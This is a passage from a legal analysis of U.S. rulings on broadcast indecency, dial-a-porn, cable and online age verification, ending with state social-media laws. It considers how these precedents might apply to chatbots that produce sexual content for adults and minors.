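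The 1988 decision accepted the FCC's definition of indecency but not its new hours. The judges wanted evidence that a later start for indecent programs would help parents supervise their children without restricting adults too much. They also wanted fixed hours, because a station that learns only afterward whether children were listening will avoid risky programs. Senator Jesse Helms then persuaded Congress to order a 24-hour ban. Chief Judge Mikva held in 1991 that the earlier decision already ruled out such a ban, since it had required some reasonable period for indecent programs.

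### Counting children after midnight

Before losing that case, the FCC had gathered evidence for the 24-hour ban and received more than 92,500 responses. The agency reported in *Enforcement of Prohibitions Against Broadcast Indecency in 18 U.S.C. § 1464* (1990) that an average of 716,000 Americans aged 12 to 17 were listening to the radio at any given time between midnight and 6 a.m. The number peaked at about 1.47 million just after midnight and fell to 309,000 shortly before 4 a.m. The FCC concluded that children were listening at every hour and that only a total ban would protect them.

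The radio station KDVS used the same figures to argue the opposite. The teenagers listening were only about 3.5% of 12- to 17-year-olds and 0.35% of the whole population. Both presentations are accurate, but neither measures how many teenagers heard indecent material, because the ratings counted all radio listeners regardless of what was playing. Public radio, which had brought one of the challenges, had almost no teenage audience at any hour.

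The FCC also found few figures on radio listening by children under 12, and no figures by age for television viewing between 2 and 6 a.m. One survey in the New York area found that in 99.6% of households with children aged 6 to 11, none of them listened to Howard Stern's morning show. But Morality in Media, a group that supported the 24-hour ban, cited an estimate by the ratings firm Arbitron that about 10,600 people aged 12 to 17 listened to it. The case for restricting late-night hours was therefore mostly about teenagers, who have a stronger claim than young children to choose for themselves.

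The parties also disagreed about parental supervision. Broadcasters commissioned a survey of 1,000 homes and reported that more than 98% of children were under a parent's supervision between midnight and 6 a.m. The FCC answered that sleeping parents are not supervising their children. The average household with radios had more than five of them, and 63% of homes with television had more than one set. The objection is sensible, but the agency used it to defend a round-the-clock ban, even though its own figures showed that the audience fell steeply during the night.

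### How a favor to public stations set the line at 10 p.m.

Congress tried again in 1992, this time allowing indecent broadcasts to start at midnight. The D.C. Circuit reheard the case en banc, with all its eligible judges, in *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.* (1995). Judge James Buckley, writing for a majority of seven, found that the midnight start would have been constitutional on its own. The court struck down the ban between 10 p.m. and midnight only because Congress had let certain public stations air indecent programs during those hours. Children could hear an indecent program at 10:30 on those stations as easily as on any other, so the exception undermined the reason for restricting the others.

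The 10 p.m. start is thus an accident of drafting. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents*, filed in the Supreme Court in November 1995, 4.3 million viewers aged 12 to 17 were watching television between 11 and 11:30 on weeknights. The average fell to 3.1 million between 11:30 p.m. and 1 a.m. and to under a million shortly before 2 a.m. On those figures, a 10 p.m. start leaves millions of teenagers in the audience. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court upholds regulation of indecent broadcasts* reports that the majority had told Congress it could restore the midnight start by applying it to every station. The government did not appeal the loss of the two hours, the FCC (1995) changed its rules that August, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the broadcasters' appeal.

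The majority said it was applying strict scrutiny, but it gave Congress more room than that test usually allows. It saw the adult and child audiences as two declining curves and thought legislators should decide where along them to draw the line. It also held that Congress did not need psychiatrists to tell it that sexually explicit programs could coarsen young minds. The government would have a hard time defending the 1992 law under the standard of proof from *Brown*, which was decided sixteen years after this ruling.

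### What adults lost

The Department of Justice argued that adults still had a meaningful opportunity to watch and listen. At midnight, 15% of adults in Chicago and 18% in Washington were watching broadcast television. Others could stay up later, buy recordings or tape the program. But five years earlier, the FCC had reasoned that late-night hours could not protect children because they also knew how to tape programs. If taping leaves adults with only a small loss, the restriction gives children in the same house equally little protection.

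Judge Patricia Wald, who had written a 1993 panel opinion against the midnight rule, dissented from the full D.C. Circuit's decision with two colleagues. She feared that a safe harbor limited to the hours after midnight would be "in reality a ship's graveyard". She argued that because indecent speech is protected, the difference between moving it and banning it is crucial, and judges could not leave the details to Congress. The midnight rule would have barred indecent broadcasts during nearly all the hours when working people are awake.

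In her view, the government should have asked when parents are least able to supervise their children and restricted those hours. Instead, it had asked only when children were in the audience, a test that could justify a ban at almost any time. She also pointed out that stations could air indecent programs from 8 p.m. during the litigation. The government had produced no evidence that this had hurt any child.

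Wald also worried that adults would lose more than obvious smut. The FCC judged indecency case by case and treated news value as only one factor. It had proposed a $2,000 penalty against a station whose hosts read aloud a magazine interview in which a woman described an alleged rape by a well-known preacher. The hosts had said the account made them sick. Broadcasters who cannot predict such decisions will keep serious programs off the air during the day as well.

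Chief Judge Harry Edwards, also dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought the government's two aims conflicted. He reasoned that a law meant to help parents would let them decide, but this one removed the programs before any parent could choose. He found considerable evidence that violence on television led to antisocial behavior, and none in the record that indecency harmed anyone. Yet the law restricts indecency more than violence, which Breyer later criticized in *Brown*.

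Edwards mainly objected to the idea that broadcasting deserves less protection than other media. By 1995 most American homes with television had cable, which carried more indecency than broadcast stations and had no late-night rule. The majority had even noted that parents who wanted such programs could get them on cable. Edwards wondered how Congress could protect children by restricting indecency on broadcast channels if a child could find worse on cable by changing the channel.

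There was a practical answer to Edwards at the time. The FCC had pointed out in 1990 that cable companies had to supply a lockbox on request and telephone companies could use access codes, but parents had no comparable device for radio or for most television sets. On this reasoning, the special treatment of broadcasting depends on the tools available, not on anything permanent about the medium. Wald drew that conclusion in 1995, when Congress was considering the V-chip, a device that lets parents block programs by rating. Congress required the V-chip in new televisions the following year, but the safe-harbor hours stayed the same.

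### A telephone call is a choice

The Supreme Court had already declined to extend *Pacifica* to the telephone. In the 1980s, companies sold recorded sexual messages that customers heard by dialing a number, a business known as dial-a-porn. Congress banned both indecent and obscene messages, for adults and minors alike. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Court struck down the ban on indecent messages. It called *Pacifica* "an emphatically narrow ruling" about a broadcast that could intrude on a home without warning. A dial-a-porn customer has to take "affirmative steps" to hear the message and can hardly be surprised by it.

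The telephone was as common in American homes as the radio, and a child could use either. The important difference was that companies could screen callers. The FCC had developed rules requiring credit cards, access codes or scrambled messages, and the government had no good evidence that these failed. The Court accepted that a few of the most "enterprising and disobedient" young people would get through. It treated a total ban as a repeat of Michigan's mistake in *Butler*.

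Justice Scalia agreed but warned that the answer could change with the material. The more narrowly courts define obscenity, the more pornographic the remaining "indecent" category becomes, and the more reasonable it is to insist on keeping minors away from it. He also did not rule out a ban if no alternative adequately protected minors. The FCC relied on this to defend its 24-hour ban on indecent broadcasts.

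Congress rewrote the telephone law within months. Phone companies that handled the billing had to block indecent services by default, unless a subscriber asked for them in writing. A federal appeals court in California upheld the new version in 1991, in an opinion by Judge Aldisert. Adults could still hear anything legal at any hour once they had requested it.

### Blocking at the household's request

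Cable was much closer to broadcasting, because some of the material did arrive uninvited. Cable companies scrambled sexual channels so that only subscribers could watch, but fragments of picture or sound could still "bleed" into other homes. A 1996 statute required companies to scramble these channels fully or show them only when children were unlikely to be watching, which the FCC set at 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Full scrambling was expensive, so most companies chose the late hours, and their subscribers lost the channels for two-thirds of the day.

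In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy applied strict scrutiny and pointed to another section of the same act, which required cable companies to block a channel completely, at no charge, for any household that asked. That section had been the only blocking rule in force for over a year, and fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had used it. The late-night rule took away a large share of what adults wanted to see, since between 30% and 50% of all viewing of adult programming took place before 10 p.m.

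Few requests for blocking could mean that few families minded signal bleed, or that few knew they could ask. Kennedy held that the government had to show which explanation was right, and it had not shown that signal bleed was a widespread problem. He thought a well-publicized right to request blocking would work, even if parents had to make a phone call.

Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, took the low figure as a sign that the system had failed. He argued that parents had to discover the problem, learn about the right and get the company to act, and that many children were home alone before anyone noticed. His account of family life is persuasive, but it does not fully answer Kennedy, because cable companies could block one home without affecting the neighbor's service, which no radio station could do in 1973. The Court had also refused in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) to treat the internet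 like broadcasting.

### What remains of the broadcast rule

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Pacifica*, and broadcast stations still may not air indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The rule does not cover cable, satellite or streaming services, so a streaming service can lawfully show an indecent comedy special at noon, when a broadcast station cannot.

The Court had a chance to reconsider *Pacifica* in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), which concerned stray expletives at two awards shows and a few seconds of nudity in a police drama. It threw out the FCC's findings because the agency had not given the networks fair notice that it would act against such brief moments. The justices therefore did not decide the First Amendment question, although Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote separately that *Pacifica* had been wrong from the start. The FCC kept its power, and in 2015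 it proposed a $325,000 penalty against a Virginia station that had shown a sexual image for about three seconds in an early evening newscast.

### Is a chatbot more like a radio or a telephone?

A 35-year-old's request to a chatbot for an explicit story closely resembles the call in *Sable*. The user asked for the story, so it doesn't cause the unexpected exposure that Stevens compared to a first blow. Interactivity also tends to strengthen the speaker's First Amendment claim, since the Congressional Research Service notes that it was part of the Supreme Court's reason for protecting video games.

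The comparison is weaker when the chatbot introduces sexual material on its own. A role-play that begins as a school story can turn sexual without the user prompting it, and a companion chatbot may send messages nobody requested. A 15-year-old who receives sexual material this way is in much the same position as the boy who heard the *Pacifica* broadcast in the car. A law limited to unrequested sexual material could rely on *Pacifica* more plausibly than one that also covered stories users ask for.

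Chatbots are also easy for children to reach, as the radio was in *Pacifica*. Dial-a-porn cost money and appeared on the telephone bill, while many chatbots are free, and a child too young to read can talk to one that accepts speech. But easy access alone does not justify restricting what adults can receive, or the Court would have upheld the ban on indecent telephone messages in *Sable*. It justified the restriction in *Pacifica* because a radio station could not tell children from adults.

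A chatbot company can separate adults from minors, at least roughly, because it answers each user separately and can attach different settings to different accounts. A time-of-day rule would be much cruder, since it would treat every user as a minor by day and as an adult by night. The 35-year-old who wants an explicit story at noon would have to wait until 10 p.m., and a 15-year-old who was still awake then could have it too. For the message about suicide, the hour is no guide to how careful the reply should be.

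Restricting programs to late-night hours does have one advantage over separate settings for each account, since nobody has to prove their age. A listener in 1995 could hear an indecent program at 11 p.m. without giving a name, a birthdate or a credit card number. With account settings, the 35-year-old can have the story at noon, but the company first has to decide whether to believe that the user is 35.

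## How much may an age check burden adults?

Online age limits usually require adults to prove their age too, because website operators cannot see their visitors. Three Supreme Court rulings address how far a legislature may require this proof for sexual material. The Court ruled against Congress in 1997 and 2004 and for Texas in 2025. Over that period, the technology improved and legislators wrote narrower laws. But the Court also adopted a test that is easier for such laws to satisfy, and the justices disagree about whether the earlier rulings allowed this.

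### The Communications Decency Act

Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996, when about 40 million people used the internet. The act made it a crime to knowingly send an "indecent" message to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual or excretory material where a minor could see it. Each crime carried up to two years in prison. The Senate adopted these provisions without a hearing.

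In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), Justice Stevens, writing for seven justices, struck down both provisions except for the ban on sending minors obscene material, which nobody contested. Congress had used only the offensiveness part of the obscenity test and left out the exception for works of serious value. It had also made no allowance for parents. Stevens wrote that a parent who emailed birth-control information to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison if the college town found the message offensive, even if nobody at home did. Unlike New York's law in *Ginsberg*, the Act could therefore have covered an answer to the contraception question in the running example.

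The government argued that adults could avoid breaking the law by not sending indecent messages to people they knew were minors. Stevens replied that most of the internet was open to everyone. If the members of a 100-person chat group knew that one of them was 16, every adult would have to avoid sending the group indecent messages. Anyone who disliked the conversation could stop it by logging on and announcing that their 17-year-old child would be present.

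### Why the age-check defense failed

The Act excused speakers who checked ages with a credit card, an adult access code or something similar. The trial court's findings on how age checks worked in 1996 suggested that this defense was not usable. If it had been, adults might have lost little more than convenience.

For email, newsgroups and chat rooms, the court found no effective way to learn a user's age. A website could ask for a credit card, but only if it was selling something or paying an agency to verify the card. The cost would have forced many noncommercial sites to close, and adults without a card would have lost access. Even mild requirements annoyed people, as when the online magazine HotWired received many complaints for asking readers to register with a name, an email address and a password they chose.

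Commercial pornographers could easily use the card-check defense because they already charged for access. A charity that published safer-sex advice could not afford to. The U.S. Supreme Court noted the irony that the defense might protect sellers of obscene material while doing little for speakers with something valuable to say. The government also had no evidence that card checks kept minors from posing as adults.

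Another defense excused anyone who took "effective" steps in good faith. The government suggested that speakers could label their indecent material so that filters on home computers would catch it. Stevens answered that such filters did not yet exist, and that a speaker could never know whether every parent was using them.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with much of the result. She saw the Act as an attempt to create "adult zones" on the internet. In the physical world, a minor has to enter such a zone in person and cannot easily hide their age. Internet users in 1997 could conceal who they were, so speakers could not be sure of reaching only adults, but O'Connor thought screening technology might eventually solve this.

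She would also have upheld the Act for conversations between one adult and people the adult knew were minors, because the restriction would burden no other adult. Her reasoning would support giving a milder chatbot reply to a user known to be 15.

### Filters or credit cards

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial material on the World Wide Web that was "harmful to minors". The act defined that term by adapting the obscenity test to people under 17. Violators faced up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Site operators again had a defense if they checked ages by credit card, access code or any other reasonable and feasible method.

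A federal trial court suspended the Child Online Protection Act before anyone had faced prosecution. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court kept it suspended by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy applied strict scrutiny and asked whether something less restrictive would protect minors at least as well. He thought filtering software on home computers probably would. With filters, adults who have no children don't need to identify themselves, parents can switch the software off, and no speaker risks prison.

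Kennedy thought that filters might also work better. One witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, and American operators could move there too. Filters can block foreign sites and screen email, while a minor with a credit card can easily pass an age check. Congress had set up a commission to compare the options, and the commission rated filters more effective. It gave 7.4 to filters on a provider's server and 6.5 to filters on a user's computer, compared with 5.9 for adult identification services and 5.5 for credit card checks. The trial court had no figures on how often filters made mistakes. Kennedy counted this against the government, which had to prove that filters were less effective.

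The ruling was provisional. The trial court's findings dated from early 1999, and Kennedy sent the case back so that both sides could update the evidence. He left open the possibility that the government could prove its case.

Justice Breyer, dissenting with Rehnquist and O'Connor, also applied strict scrutiny but would have upheld the law. He did not think filters were an alternative to the law, because families could already buy them and children were still finding pornography. Filters missed some pornography and blocked many innocent pages. They cost about $40 and depended on parents having time to supervise their children, even at a friend's house. Age checks were cheaper, since a site could store a card number for 15 to 20 cents, or a user could pay a verification service less than $20 a year.

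Breyer accepted that some adults would be embarrassed to identify themselves. But he thought the law covered very little that adults had a right to see, because material that appeals to adolescents' prurient interest and has no serious value for them would nearly always be obscene for adults too.

Kennedy compared the law with the best alternative Congress could have promoted, while Breyer compared it with the existing situation. Kennedy's approach protects speech better, because under Breyer's comparison almost any restriction adds something to the safeguards already in place. But Kennedy's approach can demand too much of a legislature. Breyer pointed out that one can always imagine the government giving every family a free computer with filters installed, and no government can disprove such "magic solutions". Justice Thomas joined Kennedy's opinion in 2004, but the Texas decision he wrote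 in 2025 uses a test much closer to Breyer's comparison.

### What Texas required

Texas passed H.B. 1181 in 2023 with one opposing vote. It applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors, which is again judged by an adapted obscenity test. These sites must verify that anyone trying to see the material is at least 18. They can ask for government-issued identification or use "transactional data", such as job or mortgage records. The law also allows digital identification, but Texas did not yet issue any. A site can run the check itself or hire another company to do it.

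| | Communications Decency Act (1996) | Child Online Protection Act (1998) | Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Indecent or patently offensive messages online | Commercial web material harmful to minors | Commercial sites with more than one-third such material |
| Who counts as a minor | Under 18 | Under 17 | Under 18 |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison | Six months in prison and a $50,000 fine | $10,000 a day, plus $250,000 if minors gain access |
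| Role of the age check | A defense that the speaker must prove | A defense that the speaker must prove | A duty, and the state must prove that the site failed in it |
| Test and result | Strict scrutiny, struck down | Strict scrutiny, kept suspended | Intermediate scrutiny, upheld |

The one-third threshold leaves out social media sites with less sexual material than that, and the law explicitly exempts search engines. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fall below the threshold too, since most of what it writes has nothing to do with sex, though that share is hard to measure for a service that writes its material on request. If so, the law would not require an age check before the 15-year-old could ask it for the explicit story. The law would more easily cover a chatbot built for erotic role-play.

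A pornography industry trade association, several site operators and a performer sued. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, but the Fifth Circuit applied rational basis review and allowed them. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the requirement 6–3.

### Proof of age as part of the age limit

Thomas began with *Ginsberg*, which lets states keep minors from material that is obscene for them. He reasoned that a power to do something includes the ordinary means of doing it, and that asking for proof of age is the ordinary way to enforce an age limit. Texas also asks for proof of age when people marry or register to vote. He noted that even the honest-mistake defense in *Ginsberg* required some attempt to check the buyer's age. Otherwise a seller could claim not to know it.

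Thomas then went further, arguing that if a state may ask for proof of age, nobody, including adults, has a First Amendment right to see the material without providing it. He described the speech as unprotected "to the extent the State seeks only to verify age". Adults still have a right to the material itself, so Texas could not ban it for them.

Thomas concluded that the law therefore burdened adults' speech only incidentally. He compared it to the ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court upheld in 1968 against a man who had burned his in protest. That ban protected a government document and affected the protest only as a side effect, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. Thomas thought that Texas was similarly regulating an unprotected activity, viewing the material without proof of age, and that the burden on adults who did prove their age was a side effect.

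Thomas also had a practical reason to avoid strict scrutiny. He thought it should almost always be fatal to a law, and he could find only one First Amendment case in which the Court had held that a law triggered it and survived. So applying it here might endanger the ordinary ID checks that shops have carried out for decades. But he also rejected rational basis review as too weak. Texas had conceded that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age, and Thomas wanted a test that would let courts reject such tricks.

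### A burden or a ban

The challengers relied on *Reno*, *Ashcroft* and the cases on dial-a-porn and cable television, where the Court had applied strict scrutiny. Thomas answered that those laws had banned speech for adults, while Texas only required adults to verify their age first. In *Reno*, the age-check defense was "illusory" because most speakers had no workable way to use it. In *Ashcroft*, an operator who checked every visitor could still be charged with a crime and have to prove the checks in court.

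Thomas also argued that the internet had changed too much for the older cases to settle the matter. In 1999 only two in five American households had internet access, usually over a slow telephone connection. By 2024, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. In 2019 Pornhub alone published 1.36 million hours of new material.

The distinction between a burden and a ban explains *Reno* well, because many speakers in 1997 could not have separated adults from minors. It explains *Ashcroft* less well, since commercial pornography sites could check ages and many already did. It explains *Playboy*, the cable case, least well, because adults could still watch at night and the Court had said that content-based burdens must meet the same test as bans. Thomas replied that this principle applies only to fully protected speech, and that sexual material of this kind is protected for adults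 but not for minors. His reading makes the cases consistent, but the Court in *Playboy* had not stated this limit.

### Applying the easier test

Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas had to show that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the law, and that the law did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Thomas thought the law easily met both requirements. Online gambling sites and car rental companies already used the kinds of proof of age that the law required, and many pornography sites had used them since the 1990s.

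The challengers proposed filters on children's devices, or a rule requiring internet providers to block adult sites unless a household opts in. Thomas answered that Texas could reject these options even if they worked as well or better, so the argument that had won in 2004 no longer mattered. The challengers also pointed out that minors could find pornography through search engines and social media, which Texas had mostly left alone. Similar gaps had helped defeat California in *Brown*, but a state facing intermediate scrutiny may address one part of a problem at a time.

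The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether a site must check visitors to all its pages or only the sexual ones, whether a face scan would count as proof, or whether the material has to be obscene for 17-year-olds or only for younger children. If such a law covered a chatbot and required the company to check everyone before the first message, an adult would need to show identification even to ask about contraception.

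### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that minors have no right to this material and that Texas had a compelling reason to keep it from them, but she objected to the law's effect on adults. The law identifies sites by their sexual content and makes it harder and less private for adults to see speech that the Constitution protects for them. She considered this a direct burden on speech because of its content, which ordinarily means strict scrutiny. The Texas law regulates only speech, unlike the draft-card law, which applied to anyone who destroyed a card, whether or not they were protesting.

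She called Thomas's account of the right circular because he defined adults' rights as never including freedom from the check, then concluded that the check does not directly burden those rights. This criticism is persuasive. Asking for proof may be a normal way to enforce an age limit, but that does not settle how much trouble a state may put adults to, as Thomas accepted when he discussed the parental affidavit. Both sides therefore agree that some checks go too far, and the remaining dispute is whether a state must choose the least burdensome check that works.

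Kagan thought the Court had already answered that question in four cases. In the dial-a-porn case, *Reno*, *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, it had applied strict scrutiny to laws that limited adults' access to protect minors. She called the 1998 federal law a "near-twin" of the Texas one because it used the same adapted obscenity test and also let sites avoid liability by checking ages. The two laws differ on who must prove that a site checked, but she thought this would rarely affect the outcome of a trial.

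She thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny, because filters may be much less effective than age checks, as Texas claimed. In that case, a court would ask whether another kind of age check was equally effective but easier on adults. Texas might have had to accept face scans, for instance, or limit the check to a site's sexual pages.

Thomas did not share this optimism. He thought that if laws regularly passed strict scrutiny, the test would lose its force in cases where the government targets fully protected speech. Kagan worried instead that judges would make exceptions to the test whenever they expected a law they approved of to fail it. Both dangers are real, but Kagan's approach would at least have made Texas explain why it could not use a less burdensome check.

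### What an adult gives up

Thomas compared the online check to showing identification in a shop. Kagan answered that a website may end up with a record of who its visitors are and what they watch. The operator could sell that information, a hacker could steal it, or a court could order its disclosure. Thomas thought sites and verification companies had every incentive to protect their users' privacy. They do have an incentive, but customers cannot easily see how carefully a company stores its records and may learn of a failure only after a breach.

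Most states that require age checks try to reduce this risk by limiting what companies may keep. Liu and Scheffler (2026) report in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* that 25 states had age-verification laws for pornography in force by January 2026. Eighteen prohibit companies from keeping personal information after the check, and five, including Texas, prohibit them from keeping verification data at any time. Virginia's law has no privacy requirement. A ban on storage leaves less data to steal, but users still have to trust the company to obey it.

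According to Liu and Scheffler, an age check should catch minors reliably, protect personal data and be convenient for users and businesses, but improving one of these often makes another worse. For example, an identity document is harder to fake than a ticked box but reveals far more about the user. Sixteen of the 25 states explicitly accept traditional identity documents, while few name any method that does not depend on identification.

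Stigma makes the loss of anonymity more of a burden. Thomas wrote that pornography has always carried a stigma and that this has never excused the industry from regulation. He cited a 2003 ruling in which four justices thought a library user's embarrassment at asking a librarian to unblock a website was not a constitutional burden. But a conversation with a librarian need not leave a record. A chatbot's records could be more embarrassing than a list of videos, because users describe what they want in their own words.

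Adults without the right documents may lose access altogether. The trial court in *Reno* worried about people with no credit card. Under the Texas law, a person with no government-issued identification and too little financial history has no obvious way to prove their age, unless face scans are allowed. Only a minority of adults are affected, but their burden is much heavier than Thomas's comparison with a shop suggests.

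Websites have to pay for the checks. The trial court in the Texas case found that a system would cost at least $40,000 for every 100,000 verifications, or 40 cents each. That is little for a site whose customers pay by the month, but it may be a lot for a free site with many casual visitors. In *Screening Speech*, a post for a University of North Carolina law journal, Easley (2026) estimates that compliance could cost the industry tens of millions of dollars a year. Texas told the Supreme Court that one major operator had already left the state. When a site leaves, even adults who would gladly have shown identification lose access, so the burden affects them much as a ban on that site would.

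### Where the viewers went

Ford's *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025) reports that Pornhub and many other platforms blocked everyone in a number of states instead of checking ages. Studies of these laws therefore largely measure what happens when big sites withdraw. They provide less evidence about how well age checks work on sites that use them.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends data on how often people search for a term. They estimated what would have happened without a law by combining data from states that had not passed one, a method called synthetic control. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterward. They found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches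 for the largest one that did not had risen by 48.1%. People also searched more for ways around the laws.

Searches are an imperfect guide to viewing, since regular visitors can go straight to a site. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, tracked individuals' browsing instead. It found that total time on adult sites fell by only about 10% after prominent sites blocked access. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. The other 50 were on sites that blocked access, and about 40 of those hours continued, 30 through VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else, and 10 on sites that ignored the laws.

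These results suggest that the laws are easy to evade, but the headline figures do not separate minors from adults. Young children may be less likely than adults to set up a VPN, so a small overall drop could hide a larger one among them, though teenagers may do so as easily as their parents. The findings give some support to Kennedy's point from 2004, because a filter can block a site that ignores American law. Under the test in *Paxton*, however, even a modest reduction in minors' viewing could be enough for a state to justify its law.

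Ford also used Google search trends and drew a stronger conclusion. The Phoenix Center, the think tank that published his study, said the evidence showed that people easily get around the laws, which still impose substantial burdens on adults. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs*, an article in a trade publication, objected that he had made well-known mistakes, including a familiar argument about VPNs. The objection is partly justified, since a search for a VPN doesn't show the person's age or what the VPN is for.

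The Free Speech Coalition, an industry group and a plaintiff in the Texas case, argues in *Age Verification Laws Are Not Working* that teenagers commonly find sexual material on social media and messaging apps, and that the free filters already on most devices block adult sites wherever the sites are located. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is right that a threshold of one-third leaves out many of these apps.

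Evasion may also lead to further restrictions. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers who want age checks to work may be tempted to ban VPNs or block Tor, a network for browsing anonymously. Some are already discussing a VPN ban. Many employees use VPNs to connect to their company's systems, so a ban meant to protect minors from pornography would also burden adults who never visit pornographic sites.

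### How far the decision reaches

Commentators disagree about whether *Paxton* changes free speech law in general. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, says in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the decision "appeared outcome-driven". It also highlights the new idea of "partially protected speech", on which the lower level of scrutiny depends.

A case comment in the *Harvard Law Review* agrees that the Court departed from clear precedent but expects the damage to be limited. Thomas's argument works only for speech that a state may keep from minors but not from adults, and so far the Court has put only sexual material in that category. Under *Brown*, a state may not keep violent video games from minors, so it could not use this argument to demand identification from adults who want them. The same would presumably be true of a violent story from a chatbot.

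The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) presents a broader reading of the decision as possible. If a law is aimed at unprotected speech of any kind, such as fraud or defamation, courts might apply only intermediate scrutiny to the law's side effects on protected speech. The narrower reading fits the opinion better, because Thomas based each step on the power that *Ginsberg* gave states over sexual material. But lower courts have already cited the decision outside that field. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, cited it when applying intermediate scrutiny to a state law that forbids health care providers from referring minors for gender transition procedures.

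## Do age checks for pornography sites justify age checks for general services?

In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornography sites because the state could already keep that material from minors. That reasoning is hard to extend to general services, because most of what a 15-year-old reads on a social network or asks a chatbot is lawful for them. A state that wants age checks on these services has to justify the age limit first.

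The closest cases concern social media. Since June 2025, trial courts have ruled against most state laws that restrict minors' accounts, while appeals courts have been more willing to let such laws take effect. States usually combine an age limit with a parental consent requirement. They justify the limit more by how platforms hold children's attention, or by the contracts children accept when they sign up, than by what children read there.

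Many of the rulings are interim. A preliminary injunction blocks a law while the lawsuit continues, and a stay suspends a court's order, often during an appeal. In deciding whether to grant either, judges consider who is likely to win and who would be harmed by waiting. A law can therefore be in force even though no court has upheld it.

| Law | Services covered | Ages affected | Main requirement | Position after the latest major order |
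|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 3 | Platforms with users' posts, algorithms and "addictive features" | Under 16 | No accounts under 14, and a parent's consent at 14 and 15 | Enforceable during the appeal |
| Mississippi H.B. 1126 | Social platforms, with exemptions for services such as news and sports | Under 18 | A parent's consent to an account | Enforceable during the appeal |
| Ohio's parental notification act | Social platforms that target children or can expect them | Under 16 | A parent's consent to any contract, including terms of service | Broad challenge rejected, but ruling on hold |
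| California's design code | Online services that children are likely to use | Under 18 | Age estimation and protective default settings, among others | Partly blocked, and back in the trial court |
| Texas's app-store law | App stores | Under 18 | A parent's permission to download most apps | Enforceable during the lawsuits |

### Why trial courts usually rule against these laws

Since the start of June 2025, federal trial judges have ruled against laws in Florida, Mississippi, Georgia, Louisiana, Virginia and Nebraska. The judges in Louisiana, Virginia and Nebraska did so even after *Paxton*.

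Most of the judges applied strict scrutiny because of how the laws defined the services they covered. Mississippi and Virginia, for example, both exempted news, sports and similar services, and judges in both states found the laws content-based. The Virginia judge also objected to an exemption for material chosen by the provider, because it favored a company's speech over its users' speech.

States have replied that opening an account is conduct, and that a law about accounts does not regulate speech. Trial courts have rejected this argument. People open accounts to read and post, so a law that denies them an account limits what they can say and see.

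A legislature could fix the Mississippi law's definition by deleting the exemptions, but that would not address the judge's second objection. The law barred everyone under 18 who lacked a parent's consent from everything on a covered site, whether or not it could harm them. The judge thought this restriction would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Judges in Louisiana and Virginia reached the same conclusion about their states' laws, according to the Congressional Research Service.

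In June 2025, a judge in Tennessee declined to block a parental-consent law because NetChoice, the trade group behind most of these lawsuits, had not shown that it would suffer irreparable injury while the case was pending. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

### Florida's law on addictive features

Florida's 2024 law, HB 3, covers platforms that let users see one another's posts, use algorithms to select content and have features defined in the law as addictive, such as infinite scrolling. Judge Mark Walker considered the law content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, but he called it "an extraordinarily blunt instrument" for limiting children's exposure to those features and blocked much of it in June 2025.

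That November the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, stayed his injunction by two votes to one. Branch (2025), writing for the majority in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, applied the same level of scrutiny as Walker and agreed that the law was content-neutral, because it defined platforms by "a form of expression, not a subject matter". But the majority thought the law fitted its purpose well enough, because it did not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds and stopped younger children only from creating accounts on platforms with addictive features. Younger children could still look at social media without an account.

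This distinction protects readers better than speakers. A 13-year-old may be able to watch a public video without an account but usually cannot post one. In dissent, Judge Robin Rosenbaum called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face", CBS News reported. She described it as "a categorical ban on speech" for minors on the covered platforms.

Rosenbaum also objected that platforms would have to demand identifying information from every user, including adults. She expected this to discourage people from speaking about personal, political, religious and family matters. The comparison with pornography sites is weakest on this point, because an adult in Florida may have to show identification to argue about an election, while an adult in Texas shows it to see sexual material.

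Calvert (2026) points out in *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* that the order suspends Walker's injunction only while the appeal continues. The order does not settle whether HB 3 is constitutional. CCIA (2025), a technology trade group that sued alongside NetChoice, asked the court in December for a faster hearing on the merits. The following August, the Congressional Research Service still described the injunction as stayed pending appeal.

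### Three opinions on Ohio's law

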